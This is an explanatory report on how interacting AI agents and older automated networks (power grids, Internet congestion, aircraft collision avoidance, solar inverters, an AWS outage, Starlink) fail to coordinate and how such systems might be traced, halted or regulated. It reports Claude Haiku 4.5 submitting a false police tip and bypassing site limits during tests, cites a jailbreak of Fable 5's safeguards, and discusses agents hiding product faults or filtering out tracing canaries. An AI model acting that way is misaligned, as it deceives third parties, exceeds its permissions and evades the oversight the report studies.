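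The protocol worked in the fishery because it made the agents change course together, but that could be the wrong approach in a market. Kohli's simulated wealth advisers did the most damage when they sold together, and spreading out their sales made the falls smaller. Designers therefore need to know whether a system's agents should act together or take turns before choosing a protocol.

### A power grid with signals nobody can read

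*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes how several of these problems might combine in a power grid. In its scenario, some agents manage the solar panels, batteries and appliances in homes. Others combine many homes into a "virtual power plant" that sells spare electricity, and grid agents forecast demand and keep lines from overloading.

The agents develop their own compressed signals to coordinate efficiently. These work well in familiar conditions, but human operators cannot read them. Then a software fault disrupts the signals, or an attacker learns how they work and sends false ones. The signals keep changing as the agents learn, so security software has no stable pattern of normal traffic to compare them with. The agents stop balancing the grid, and failures spread from one part to the next, causing a large blackout.

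A second version begins when trading agents in the electricity market read an optimistic forecast about renewable energy and buy. Other agents see the price rise and buy too, and news reports about the rise attract still more buyers. The price ends up far above the real cost of electricity and may then suddenly collapse.

Darius and colleagues call their method exploratory. They draw on separate studies for individual steps and did not simulate the whole sequence, so the scenario is not evidence that such a blackout is likely. One study they cite found that agents could keep voltage stable while sending 30–40% fewer messages. This supports the claim that learned communication can be efficient, but it does not show that grid operators would accept signals they could not read.

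Operators could instead require a readable format, like the plain-text protocol documents in Agora. Engineers could then read the agents' messages and trace a fault to its source. They would still need independent measurements, because a readable message can contain a false reading.

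## What older networks of machines have shown

Darius and colleagues imagined their blackout, but for decades real machines have coordinated faster than people can follow, and investigators have reconstructed some of the failures. Four of the five networks described here connect machines with many owners. Amazon alone owns the fifth, so it shows which problems remain when one company controls the whole network.

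### Congestion on the Internet

Computers send data over the Internet in small packets, which machines called routers pass along. A router queues packets that arrive faster than it can forward them and discards new arrivals once the queue is full. TCP, a protocol that researchers funded by the US Defense Department designed in the 1970s, requires the sending computer to wait for an acknowledgement of each packet and resend the packet if none arrives in time.

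In October 1986, the link between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards away, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Jacobson's *Congestion Avoidance and Control* describes this as the first of a series of "congestion collapses". A 2,000-character page that had taken half a second to send would have taken almost seven minutes.

The senders were making the congestion worse. As queues grew, acknowledgements arrived late, so computers treated their packets as lost and sent second copies of packets that were still waiting, which made the queues longer. Jacobson and Karels (1988), in a revised version of the paper, attribute much of the problem to the software that implemented the protocol rather than to the protocol itself. They found that the "obvious" way to write that software can produce exactly the wrong response to congestion. By then, the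 machines connecting networks commonly dropped 10% of the packets they received.

Under the remedy, a sender treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion and halves its limit on packets in transit. It then raises the limit by about one packet per round trip until it loses another. A sender with a limit of 32 packets would fall to 16 and need 16 round trips to get back to 32. New connections start with a single packet and build up.

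Senders following this rule don't need to know how many of them there are, unlike the thirty agents in the over-correction example. If every sender halves its own traffic, the total halves regardless of the number of senders.

Nobody could order the Internet's users to adopt the remedy. Jacobson and Karels put it into Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system, which many universities and companies used or copied, so it spread as people updated their computers. In 1989, the Internet's standards body required connected computers to follow the main rules, but it could not punish anyone who ignored them.

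A sender can still gain by ignoring the rule, because if it keeps sending at full speed it can take the capacity that others give up. The rule has held up well anyway, perhaps because most people never touch this part of their computer's software and its few developers all need a working network. Engineers have also improved the rule without requiring everyone to change at once. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* describes TCP Vegas, a 1994 version that also monitors delay and can slow down when it grows, before packets are lost. Google later used delay in its method, BBR.

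### How two aircraft decide which one climbs

Airliners carry a device called TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) in case air traffic controllers fail to keep them apart. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the standard, and national authorities and manufacturers apply it.

A TCAS unit repeatedly queries nearby aircraft for their distance and altitude. If a collision looks possible within about 20 to 48 seconds, it warns the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the danger continues, it gives an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". Before giving the instruction, it sends its chosen direction to the other aircraft's unit, which chooses the opposite. If both units pick the same direction at the same moment, the one on the aircraft with the higher identification number reverses its choice. The units are negotiating terms,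 but the negotiation is very easy because both crews want to survive and neither has much reason to care who climbs.

The *ACAS Safety Letter* from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, estimates that airborne collision avoidance systems reduce the risk of collision by a factor of 25 when both aircraft have the device and both pilots obey it. The letter was written soon after Europe made these systems compulsory for airlines in 2000.

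On the night of 1 July 2002, one crew did not. A Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo plane with two were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, gives this sequence:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| **50** | Both TCAS units warn of traffic |
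| **43** | The controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend |
| **36** | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, and both descend |
| **29** | The controller repeats the order to the Tupolev |
| **13** | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear the message |
| **8** | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| **0** | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

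The two units had agreed on a solution that would have worked. But TCAS did not send its instructions to the controller, so he could not see that he was contradicting them. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down.

Several other safeguards had failed that night. The controller was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had left him without the visual alert that would have shown him the conflict and without his direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. A controller in Karlsruhe received an alert more than two minutes before the collision and tried to call Zurich, but could not get through.

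The rules did not make clear whether the crew should obey TCAS or air traffic control. One part of the Tupolev's manual prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS instruction, while wording elsewhere gave air traffic control the highest priority. The BFU concluded that the rules published by ICAO, national authorities, airlines and the manufacturer were incomplete and partly contradictory.

People in aviation already knew that controllers' instructions could conflict with TCAS. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), which its staff were preparing when the collision happened, included an incident in which a controller gave an instruction opposite to TCAS's. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) describes a near miss in Japan in January 2001, when a trainee controller's instructions conflicted with TCAS. The two Japan Airlines aircraft carried 677 people and, by Albright's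 account, missed each other by 35 feet.

The fix was mostly a change of rules. In October 2002, the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller told them otherwise. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* reports that ICAO gave TCAS priority in November 2003, 16 months after the collision.

Engineers have also tried to make the system depend less on pilots following its instructions exactly. SESAR's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, from a European air traffic research programme, notes that pilots often do not respond exactly as TCAS expects, which makes it less effective. The programme studied linking TCAS to the autopilot. A newer system, ACAS Xa, relies on fewer assumptions about what pilots will do. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* found that its safety benefit was 16–24% greater than that of the latest version of TCAS when pilots followed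 instructions, and about 47% greater when one pilot did not. ACAS Xa also gave about 60% fewer instructions, though it performed slightly worse in some situations.

### A safety rule for solar panels

Europe's power grid runs at a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles per second. The frequency rises when power stations produce more electricity than people use and falls when they produce less. Every solar installation has an inverter, which converts the panels' current into the form the grid uses and can measure the grid's frequency for itself.

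Until 2011, solar inverters in Germany had to switch off as a safety measure as soon as the grid frequency reached 50.2 Hz. If a fault cuts a neighbourhood off from the main grid, solar panels can keep the local wires live, which endangers people who expect them to be dead. An unusual frequency is a sign that this has happened. While there were few panels, it hardly mattered if they all switched off together.

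Generous subsidies then led to a boom in solar power. *Grid-related ancillary services*, an account by the German economics ministry (BMWi), cites a study which found that about 9 gigawatts of solar power could drop off the grid at once if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz on a sunny day. That is the output of roughly 9 to 13 large power stations, and the European grid had reserves to replace only 3 gigawatts.

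The inverters would have turned a small surplus into a large shortage. The shortage could then have grown, because many wind, biomass and other small plants were set to switch off when the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz. These plants had a total capacity of 27 gigawatts, according to a later study. Grid operators can stop a fall in frequency by automatically cutting off some customers. But ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, warned in *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014) that until the inverters were changed, the first round of cuts would not be enough when small plants were producing a lot of power.

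Engineers found the problem before it caused a blackout. The inverters exchanged no messages, but they could all have disconnected at once because they measured the same grid frequency and followed the same rule. None of them was faulty. DNV's *The German 50.2 Hz problem* concludes that engineers need to test the whole system as well as each component.

Germany's government could order solar systems to be refitted, but the work took years. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), from a German forum on grid technology, estimated that the refit would cost €65–175 million. The study recommended including systems larger than 10 kilowatts that had started operating after 1 September 2005, according to NS Energy. The government made the refit compulsory in 2012. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reports that the work on medium-sized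 systems missed its deadline because it involved so many grid operators, owners, installers and manufacturers.

The new settings spread out the response. Suppose 9 gigawatts of inverters switch off at evenly spaced points between 50.2 and 51.5 Hz. Each rise of 0.1 Hz then removes only about 0.7 gigawatts, and the frequency may stop rising before most of the inverters react. Kohli's simulated wealth advisers benefited similarly when their selling limits varied. Clean Energy Wire reports that inverters across Europe have had to reduce their output gradually since 2018, and that in some cases this has already helped to steady the grid.

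No country could remove the danger alone, because the grid runs from Portugal to Turkey. ENTSO-E calculated that even after the German and Italian refits, about 8.2 gigawatts of capacity across the region would still switch off at 50.2 Hz, more than the safe limit of about 6. ENTSO-E could only urge other governments to order refits too.

### Three programs and one address book

The failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, began late on 19 October 2025 in its Northern Virginia data centres. Every program involved belonged to Amazon. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to the software that maintained the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

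A program called the Planner regularly wrote a new plan listing which machines should receive the database's traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, each tried to update the address records to match the latest plan. Amazon ran three so that the records would stay current if one or two failed.

The outage happened in four steps:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, started work and then became unusually slow.
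2. A second Enactor put a much newer plan in place and began deleting old ones.
3. The slow Enactor, relying on the check it had made at the start, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted that plan because it was out of date. This removed every address for the database and left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair.

Each program did its job, but two of them together erased the records that all three were meant to protect. The extra copies were a safety measure, so the case fits Perrow's argument that backups can create new kinds of accident.

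Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but by then the software that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. When the database returned, the software tried to reconnect to all of them, but there were so many that attempts expired before finishing, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it closely resembles what happened on the Internet in 1986. The engineers had no established procedure for it. They limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines, and had the connections back three hours after the addresses.

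Later that morning, an automatic health check began testing new servers before their network settings had arrived. It removed working equipment from service, put it back when the next test succeeded, then removed it again. Engineers had to turn off part of the automation to keep the equipment running. The disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m., more than 14 hours after it began.

Amazon had advantages that a group of separate owners would lack. It could read all the logs, limit every program and disable the Planner and Enactors worldwide while it fixed them. It still needed most of a day to recover, so common ownership alone does not make automated systems easy to repair.

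The safety researcher David Woods treats the outage as a benchmark for how AI agents might fail to coordinate. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) also summarises a study of 18 aviation incidents and accidents, in which some automated systems hid the faults of others. By compensating for a fault, a system could push an aircraft into an unusual state that made recovery even harder for the crew. Crews were also central to solving such problems, by changing which systems were running. People are less able to do this when, as at Amazon, the damage is complete before anyone knows about it.

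### Satellites that dodge each other

Satellite operators have the least complete agreement of the five. No international authority tells them who should move when two working satellites might collide. They usually settle it by phone or email, which can take days, according to NASA.

SpaceX has automated much of the collision avoidance for Starlink, its network of more than 10,000 Internet satellites. SpaceX (2026) told the US communications regulator that the satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026. They move when the chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, whereas the usual industry threshold is 1 in 10,000. Nobody can count the collisions this has prevented, because at such a low threshold almost all the satellites would have missed each other anyway.

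*Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) puts the number of Starlink collision-avoidance manoeuvres in the year to May 2026 at more than 355,000, over three times as many as in 2024. Part of the increase reflects the growth of the network. SpaceX has also become more cautious, lowering its threshold for manoeuvring. *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* (de Selding) pointed out a year earlier that a lower threshold makes it hard to tell how much more dangerous orbit has become.

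Most of the time, SpaceX avoids negotiation by giving way. Under its agreement with the US space agency, NASA, Starlink satellites make all the avoidance maneuvers. In return, NASA publishes its satellites' planned movements at least 24 hours ahead and does not change them. SpaceX has agreed with some other operators that they have the first chance to move when their satellites are passing through Starlink's orbits. If a risk remains nearer the time of the encounter, SpaceX acts. SpaceX says that, outside such agreements, other operators' satellites moved out of Starlink's way fewer than 20 times in six months.

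Hejduk, Miller and colleagues explain in *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* that satellites from two automated networks could still collide if each simply gives way. The US Space Force compares operators' planned paths every eight hours, but a Starlink satellite usually moves within about five hours of settling on a plan. If another network is equally quick, they may not learn of each other's plans in time. Both satellites could then climb to avoid each other and meet at the higher altitude. A rule about which satellite dodges does not fully solve this, because the other might be making a routine adjustment at the same time.

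NASA and SpaceX tested a remedy with Starling, a group of four small NASA satellites that also steer themselves. Both operators send their planned paths to a screening service that SpaceX built. The service quickly reports any close approach, and one operator accepts responsibility for moving. In the test, Starling accepted responsibility, then planned and carried out a manoeuvre without human help. NASA considers the test a success.

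The test was deliberately easy. Its designers planned to lower the alarm threshold so that fairly harmless approaches would trigger it, handle serious approaches by hand, and keep people ready with kill switches. The two operators had also worked together on the system for years. The European Space Agency is developing a more ambitious system, in which operators' software could negotiate over who moves and refer disagreements to a mediation service. ESA's *CREAM* (2025) describes a prototype on the ground, and *Pilot use and expansion of decision support and coordination systems* (Gugeanu, 2026) presents the coordination software as part of a pilot programme.

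Any such system depends on honest and accurate data. SpaceX complains that some operators publish impossible paths or exaggerate how precisely they know their satellites' positions, and that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither paths nor contact details. SpaceX has an interest in blaming others, and Bela reports in the *South China Morning Post* that the Americans and Chinese each complain about the other's satellites. All these operators want to avoid a collision, but manoeuvring uses fuel and shortens a satellite's life, so each would prefer the other to move.

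Even a system that works well leaves some risk. Hugh Lewis, an astronautics professor, told Pultarova that each manoeuvre reduces the chance of a collision to about one in a million. He expects Starlink to reach a million manoeuvres as early as June 2027. If the remaining risks were independent, the chance of at least one collision over those million manoeuvres would be about 63%. Lewis thinks the only safe solution is to keep the networks in separate orbits, but the first company to reach an altitude could then keep everyone else out.

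### Comparing the five networks

| | Were interests aligned? | Was the protocol simple and tested? | Were responses identical? | Who could order a repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Internet congestion** | Mostly, though a sender could gain by not slowing down | Simple, but early software failed under heavy traffic | Much alike in 1986, more varied now | Nobody |
| **TCAS** | Yes | Yes, except for conflicts with controllers | No, the units choose opposite directions | ICAO, through national authorities |
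| **Solar inverters** | Yes, since a blackout would help no owner | Simple, but tested one device at a time | Yes | Each country's government |
| **AWS** | Yes | More complex, with a hidden flaw | The programs were copies but ran at different speeds | Amazon |
| **Satellites** | Partly | Simple agreements between pairs, with little testing of automated ones | No, operators use different thresholds | Each government, for its own operators |

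Shared interests did not prevent failure. No inverter owner wanted a blackout and Amazon's programs had nothing to compete over, so better bargaining would not have helped in either case. Supporters of machine negotiation can point to TCAS, in which two machines reliably reach agreement when people have no time to talk. But that agreement held only as long as it included everyone who could affect the outcome, and it did not include the controller in Zurich.

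Identical rules did harm only where their effects added up. Every unit of TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, follows the same logic, which lets the units on two aircraft choose opposite directions. Inverters with the same setting, however, all pushed the grid in the same direction. Varying the settings helped, even though the inverters still had the same purpose.

The speed of repair depended less on authority than on how many separate things had to change. Germany's government could order a refit, but workers had to deal with about 200,000 installations. A change to one widely copied piece of software reached much of the Internet, although Jacobson and Karels had no power to order its adoption.

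Five well-known cases cannot show how often such networks fail, because people study the networks that go wrong, and all five had unusually good records or careful investigators.

### How AI agents resemble and differ from these machines

The AI agents in Anthropic's job-queue experiment flooded the system with repeated requests, much as computers flooded the Internet with repeated packets in 1986. A rule that made each agent wait longer after every refusal might have helped. Agents could also repeat the slow Enactor's mistake. An agent that checks its permission at the start of a long task and acts on it hours later may overwrite work that another agent has done in the meantime. The remedy is to check again immediately before acting.

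AI agents differ from aircraft collision-avoidance (TCAS) units most in how much they can say and do. A TCAS unit has only a few possible instructions, so engineers can simulate a vast number of encounters before anyone flies with it. Two AI agents negotiating a contract can propose almost anything, so no one can list the possible conversations in advance. The agents' principals may also want opposite things. An agent selling a used car may benefit its principal by hiding a fault, whereas there is nothing to gain from a TCAS unit reporting a false altitude.

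This flexibility could also help. TCAS had no way to alert the Zurich controller that his order contradicted its own, but an AI agent with a link to him could have done so. In Anthropic's experiments with conflicting orders, some agents stopped to explain the problem and ask for a person. But agents that can adapt to unexpected problems are harder to test, because they can also respond in unexpected ways.

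Agents might be easier to repair than the inverters, because many of them run on a model hosted by one company, which can change it for everyone at once. A faulty update would spread just as quickly, though. Models that people download and run themselves are more like the German inverters, since each owner has to install the fix, and the owners live in different countries, so no single government can order them all to do it.

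## Can a system that nobody owns be slowed or stopped?

Refitting Germany's solar inverters took years, although the government could order the work and every inverter had an owner. Critics expect AI agents to be worse, because a failure could spread among agents belonging to many different owners, with nobody able to stop it. To stop such a failure, someone has to notice it, find out whose agents are involved, and have the power to slow them or switch them off. Someone also has to pay for the damage, or owners will have little reason to prevent the next failure.

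### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form, indicating that it might know something about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, labelled as spam.

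Those 81 days include the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and then look into it. Anthropic owned the model and was running the test, so it didn't need another company's permission to investigate. A market crash would have attracted attention much sooner, but one false form among many automated actions is easy to miss. Quiet errors like this one can pass from agent to agent for weeks before anyone looks for them.

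The behaviour was easier to stop than to notice. Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The White House directed AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

Checking each action as it happens is one way to notice problems sooner. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends software that halts an agent or calls a person when something looks wrong, with the strictest checks on actions that are serious and hard to undo. Sending a message counts as hard to undo, and a tip about a murder is also serious, so it would get the strictest checks. But such monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and a badly tuned monitor gives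 people too many false alarms.

### Finding an agent's owner

The police learned who had sent the tip because Anthropic told them. If the owner had stayed silent, the police would have had only an odd message from an unknown sender.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose building shared systems around agents to deal with problems like this. They compare these systems to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer in ways that driving lessons alone cannot. One proposal, *identity binding*, would link an agent to a person or company that can be held accountable for it. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it only for a good reason, as Internet providers do in criminal investigations.

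Another proposal is an *agent ID*, a unique identifier for one running copy of an agent. If thousands of people use the same model and one person's copy causes trouble, a website could use the ID to block only that copy. An investigator could also use IDs to connect an agent to the helper agents it created, which matters if the agent split a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces.

Existing tools can only partly link an agent's actions to its user. A login token can identify an agent's user to one website, but it can't connect what the agent does there with what it does elsewhere. Network addresses don't reliably identify a user, because they change and several users may share one.

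An ID could also carry certificates, in which someone vouches for facts about the agent, such as which tools it can use or whether a person reviews its actions. Certificates are only as reliable as whoever issues them. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study they cite found that sites with a TRUSTe certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, presumably because the worst sites had the most to gain from being certified.

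Identification has drawbacks even when it works. A leaked list of agents and their usual behavior would help attackers choose targets, and less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers. Identification would also be difficult to require on the Philadelphia form, which was designed for people, who have no agent ID to enter. A police force that demanded proof of identity would probably receive fewer tips.

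*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that developers increasingly trace actions using identity credentials made for agents, while systems for detecting and repairing harm are less mature. Credentials help only if the other side recognises them, so their value depends on how many people adopt them. Chan and colleagues note that tools for reviewing or undoing an agent's actions are useful immediately, even to a single owner.

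*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace agents without a universal register. An authority places a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and the company that supplies the agent searches its records for that text. In tests with real agents, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to avoid them. Canaries based on meaning instead of exact words survived paraphrasing, and agents that filtered them out did worse at their own tasks. The method needs a supplier with records to search, so it can't trace an agent that someone runs at home on a downloaded model.

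### Taking away the reward for being first

Whoever governs a system may be able to slow down all its agents even if they can't identify every one. Stock exchanges are the clearest example, because they can change the rules for everyone who trades on them.

Most exchanges handle orders one at a time as they arrive, so a tiny advantage in speed can decide who gets a deal. Suppose a firm is offering 1,000 shares at $10.00 when news arrives that makes them worth $10.05. The firm tries to withdraw its offer before any of ten fast traders can accept it. If all eleven are equally quick, the firm succeeds only one time in eleven. Otherwise one of the traders buys the shares at the old price, and the firm loses $50. To cover such losses, the firm offers everyone slightly worse prices, and all eleven have a reason to spend money on faster equipment.

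The economists Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed *frequent batch auctions* as a remedy in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). In these auctions, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then fills them together at the single price where supply meets demand. In the example, the firm would nearly always have time to withdraw. If it didn't, the ten traders would have to outbid one another, which would push the price towards $10.05 and leave little profit for anyone.

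Speed would still matter when news arrived just before an auction, but that would be rare. If the traders are a ten-thousandth of a second faster than the firm, and auctions take place every tenth of a second, that head start helps them only about one time in a thousand.

Batch auctions also suit markets for AI agents like the one Microsoft simulated, where the first offer usually won. But batching only removes the reward for speed. If a million agents decide to sell because they misread the same headline, an auction will give them all the same low price. Spreading their sales over several days, as in Kohli's simulations, addresses that problem better.

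Batching also needs someone to decide when each auction runs. Agents that deal directly with each other have no common auction, and a marketplace that imposed one could lose impatient customers to a rival that did not.

### How a circuit breaker works

A batch auction constantly slows trading by an amount no person would notice, while a circuit breaker stops trading only in an emergency. The five-second pause in the 2010 Flash Crash came from a breaker on a single exchange. Market-wide breakers are older and stop trading for longer. American regulators introduced them after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow fell by more than 20% in a day, to give investors time to gather information instead of selling in a panic.

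China introduced its own in January 2016. The two systems used these limits:

| | Trading pauses for 15 minutes | Trading ends for the day |
|---|---|---|
| **United States, current rules** | Fall of 7%, and again at 13% | Fall of 20% |
| **China, January 2016** | Rise or fall of 5% | Rise or fall of 7% |

The American limits are measured against the S&P 500's close on the previous day. Under rules approved by the SEC, each of the two shorter halts can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m., shortly before the market closes.

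China's circuit breaker lasted four trading days, from 4 to 7 January, and shut the market on the first and last. On 7 January, the index of 300 large companies fell 5% within about a quarter of an hour and trading paused. When it resumed, the index took one minute to reach the 7% limit, according to the German broadcaster DW. The market traded for only 14 minutes that day, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016). Regulators suspended the breaker that evening. They said it had amplified the market's swings, according to a weekly review by BOFIT (2016), a research institute at Finland's central bank.

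### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

The usual explanation for what happened in China is the *magnet effect*. Suppose an investor needs cash this afternoon and the market is down 4.9%. If the fall reaches 5%, she won't be able to sell for at least 15 minutes, and perhaps for the rest of the day, so she sells now. Her sale pushes the market closer to the limit, which gives the next investor the same reason to hurry. China's limits made this worse because, after the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market for the day. In the United States, the first two limits are six points apart.

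In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modeled how the prospect of a trading halt affects prices. In the model, a halt traps investors with shares they may want to sell, so they become less willing to hold shares as a halt approaches, and the price has to fall further to attract buyers. They then examined trading in E-mini contracts from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that prices became more volatile as the market neared a limit, with the steepest increase close to it. This fits the model, but falling markets tend to be volatile anyway, so it is hard to tell how much volatility the breaker added.

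The American trading halts of March 2020 provide some evidence on the other side. Market-wide circuit breakers stopped trading four times in ten days as Covid-19 spread, after only one such halt in the previous three decades. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to hold back just before these halts instead of rushing to sell, and that prices on average steadied afterwards. The federation represents the exchanges that operate the breakers, so it has an interest in a favourable finding. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found mixed but mostly favourable effects in the same month. Prices were more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but investors bought more of the shares that had fallen most.

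Evidence on China is less favourable. In *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China*, Kim, Suardi and Zhao found that the trading halts failed to calm the market and made prices slower to adjust to new information. Researchers still disagree about how much of the selling came from fear of a halt.

A breaker therefore seems more likely to help when its limits are wide compared with the market's ordinary swings. Chen recommends wider limits for volatile markets such as China's. He also thinks regulators should look for direct signs that a market has stopped working, because a large fall may be a sensible response to bad news. He saw no obvious signs of a breakdown in March 2020 and suspects the market would have kept working without the halts.

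AI agents could make the magnet effect stronger, since an agent can continuously track the distance to a published limit and sell within milliseconds. The four-layer plan by Tomašev and colleagues would keep some triggers secret so that agents could not rush to leave the market just before a halt, but the agents' owners could not plan for a halt either.

### What would a halt look like outside an exchange?

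Agents that book lorries, buy copyright licences or edit software do not operate through an exchange, so only the websites they use or the companies that supply their models could halt them.

Chan and colleagues suggest that websites give agents a separate entrance, which they call an *agent channel*. If a message were tricking each agent that read it into forwarding it, a payment company could close its agent channel until the danger passed, while people kept using the ordinary website. This works only if most agents use the channel, so websites would have to make it attractive, for instance by letting agents work faster there. Chan and colleagues warned in 2025 that the opportunity to do this might not last, because agents would soon be able to use websites made for people.

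The nearest real example of a halt is a government order, issued when no cascade was under way. On 12 June 2026, the United States told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that officials were worried about a method for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It disagreed that this justified a recall, but obeyed.

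Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Forrester's *Total Recall* points out that a company able to exclude only foreign users would not have needed a total shutdown. Weak identification therefore makes halts less selective and culprits harder to find.

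This episode counts against the claim that nobody can stop a system of agents. One government and one company withdrew a model from customers around the world in a single day. But the order did not affect agents running on other models, and Anthropic said some of those models could find the same software flaws. A similar order also could not recall a model that people had already downloaded. A population of agents that depends on a few hosted models is easier to stop than one that runs on a wider variety of models, but it is also more likely to fail all at once.

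### The harm a sudden halt could do

The June halt probably did little damage. Forrester attributes this to the models being so new that most companies had not yet built them into their products. A halt a year later could disrupt hospitals, warehouses and banks.

An agent that stops halfway through a job may leave its user worse off than if it had never started. It might have paid for a shipment without booking the lorry, or sold one investment without buying its replacement. Switching to another model doesn't necessarily solve this. The research firm Gartner advised companies not to rely on Anthropic's automatic switch to its other models, and to pause any work that could not tolerate lower quality or changes in safety behaviour or tool use. If thousands of companies chose the same replacement model, they could also overload it and make their agents more alike.

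Stopping everything at once can also do harm, as it could have with Germany's inverters. If agents were balancing a power grid, an emergency switch that cut them all off could cause the blackout it was meant to prevent, so they would need to hand over their work gradually. Forrester recommends that companies test a replacement model before they need it. Chan and colleagues propose *rollbacks*, which would undo an agent's recent actions, such as deleting a file, but wouldn't work for a message it had already sent.

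### Who writes the rules

No public authority is in charge of the main agent protocols. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, in June 2025. Anthropic gave MCP to a new body under the same foundation that December. As a result, no single company owns either protocol, but maintaining a protocol's text does not give anyone the power to stop the agents that use it.

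Standards for agents are still in development. The Singapore Consensus calls standardising agent protocols a key challenge, citing work by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its discussion of identity credentials draws on the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. A common credential would make agents easier to trace, but a standards body generally cannot force anyone to adopt it.

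Financial regulators have gone further, partly because they already have power over the firms involved. After Breeden's speech in June, Seers reported in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* that the Bank was moving away from its long-held view that existing rules were enough. The Bank is considering market-wide circuit breakers, kill switches, and arrangements that would let one bank take over another's basic functions during a disruption. The last of these would address the harm a halt can cause as well as the original failure. In June, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, also called for tighter safeguards on agents.

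These are mostly plans. In April, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said firms were not yet using agents in ways that threatened the whole system (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*).

Britain also has a Critical Third Parties regime for overseeing companies that supply essential services to banks. It could cover large AI and cloud companies, which would let regulators deal with a shared supplier directly instead of through each bank. In April, the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that these powers were "sitting unused". A minister expected the first decisions about which companies to include by the end of the year. In July, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) still stressed the importance of putting the regime into operation.

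### Who pays when several agents cause a loss?

Suppose a weather company's agent wrongly forecasts a week of storms. A shop's agent reads the forecast and orders 10,000 umbrellas, and a delivery company's agent pays extra to bring them quickly. The storms never come, and the shop loses £50,000. The weather company didn't know that anyone would act on the forecast without checking it, the shop didn't know the forecast was wrong, and the developer of the model behind the shop's agent had never heard of the shop.

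Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that cases like this undermine a basic assumption of regulation, that whoever carries out an activity can foresee and control its risks. With AI agents, knowledge of the risks is divided. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how people will use it, and the user knows the task but may be unaware of the weaknesses. Other companies may have adapted the model before it reached the user. Some risks arise only when all these parts work together, so nobody could have foreseen them.

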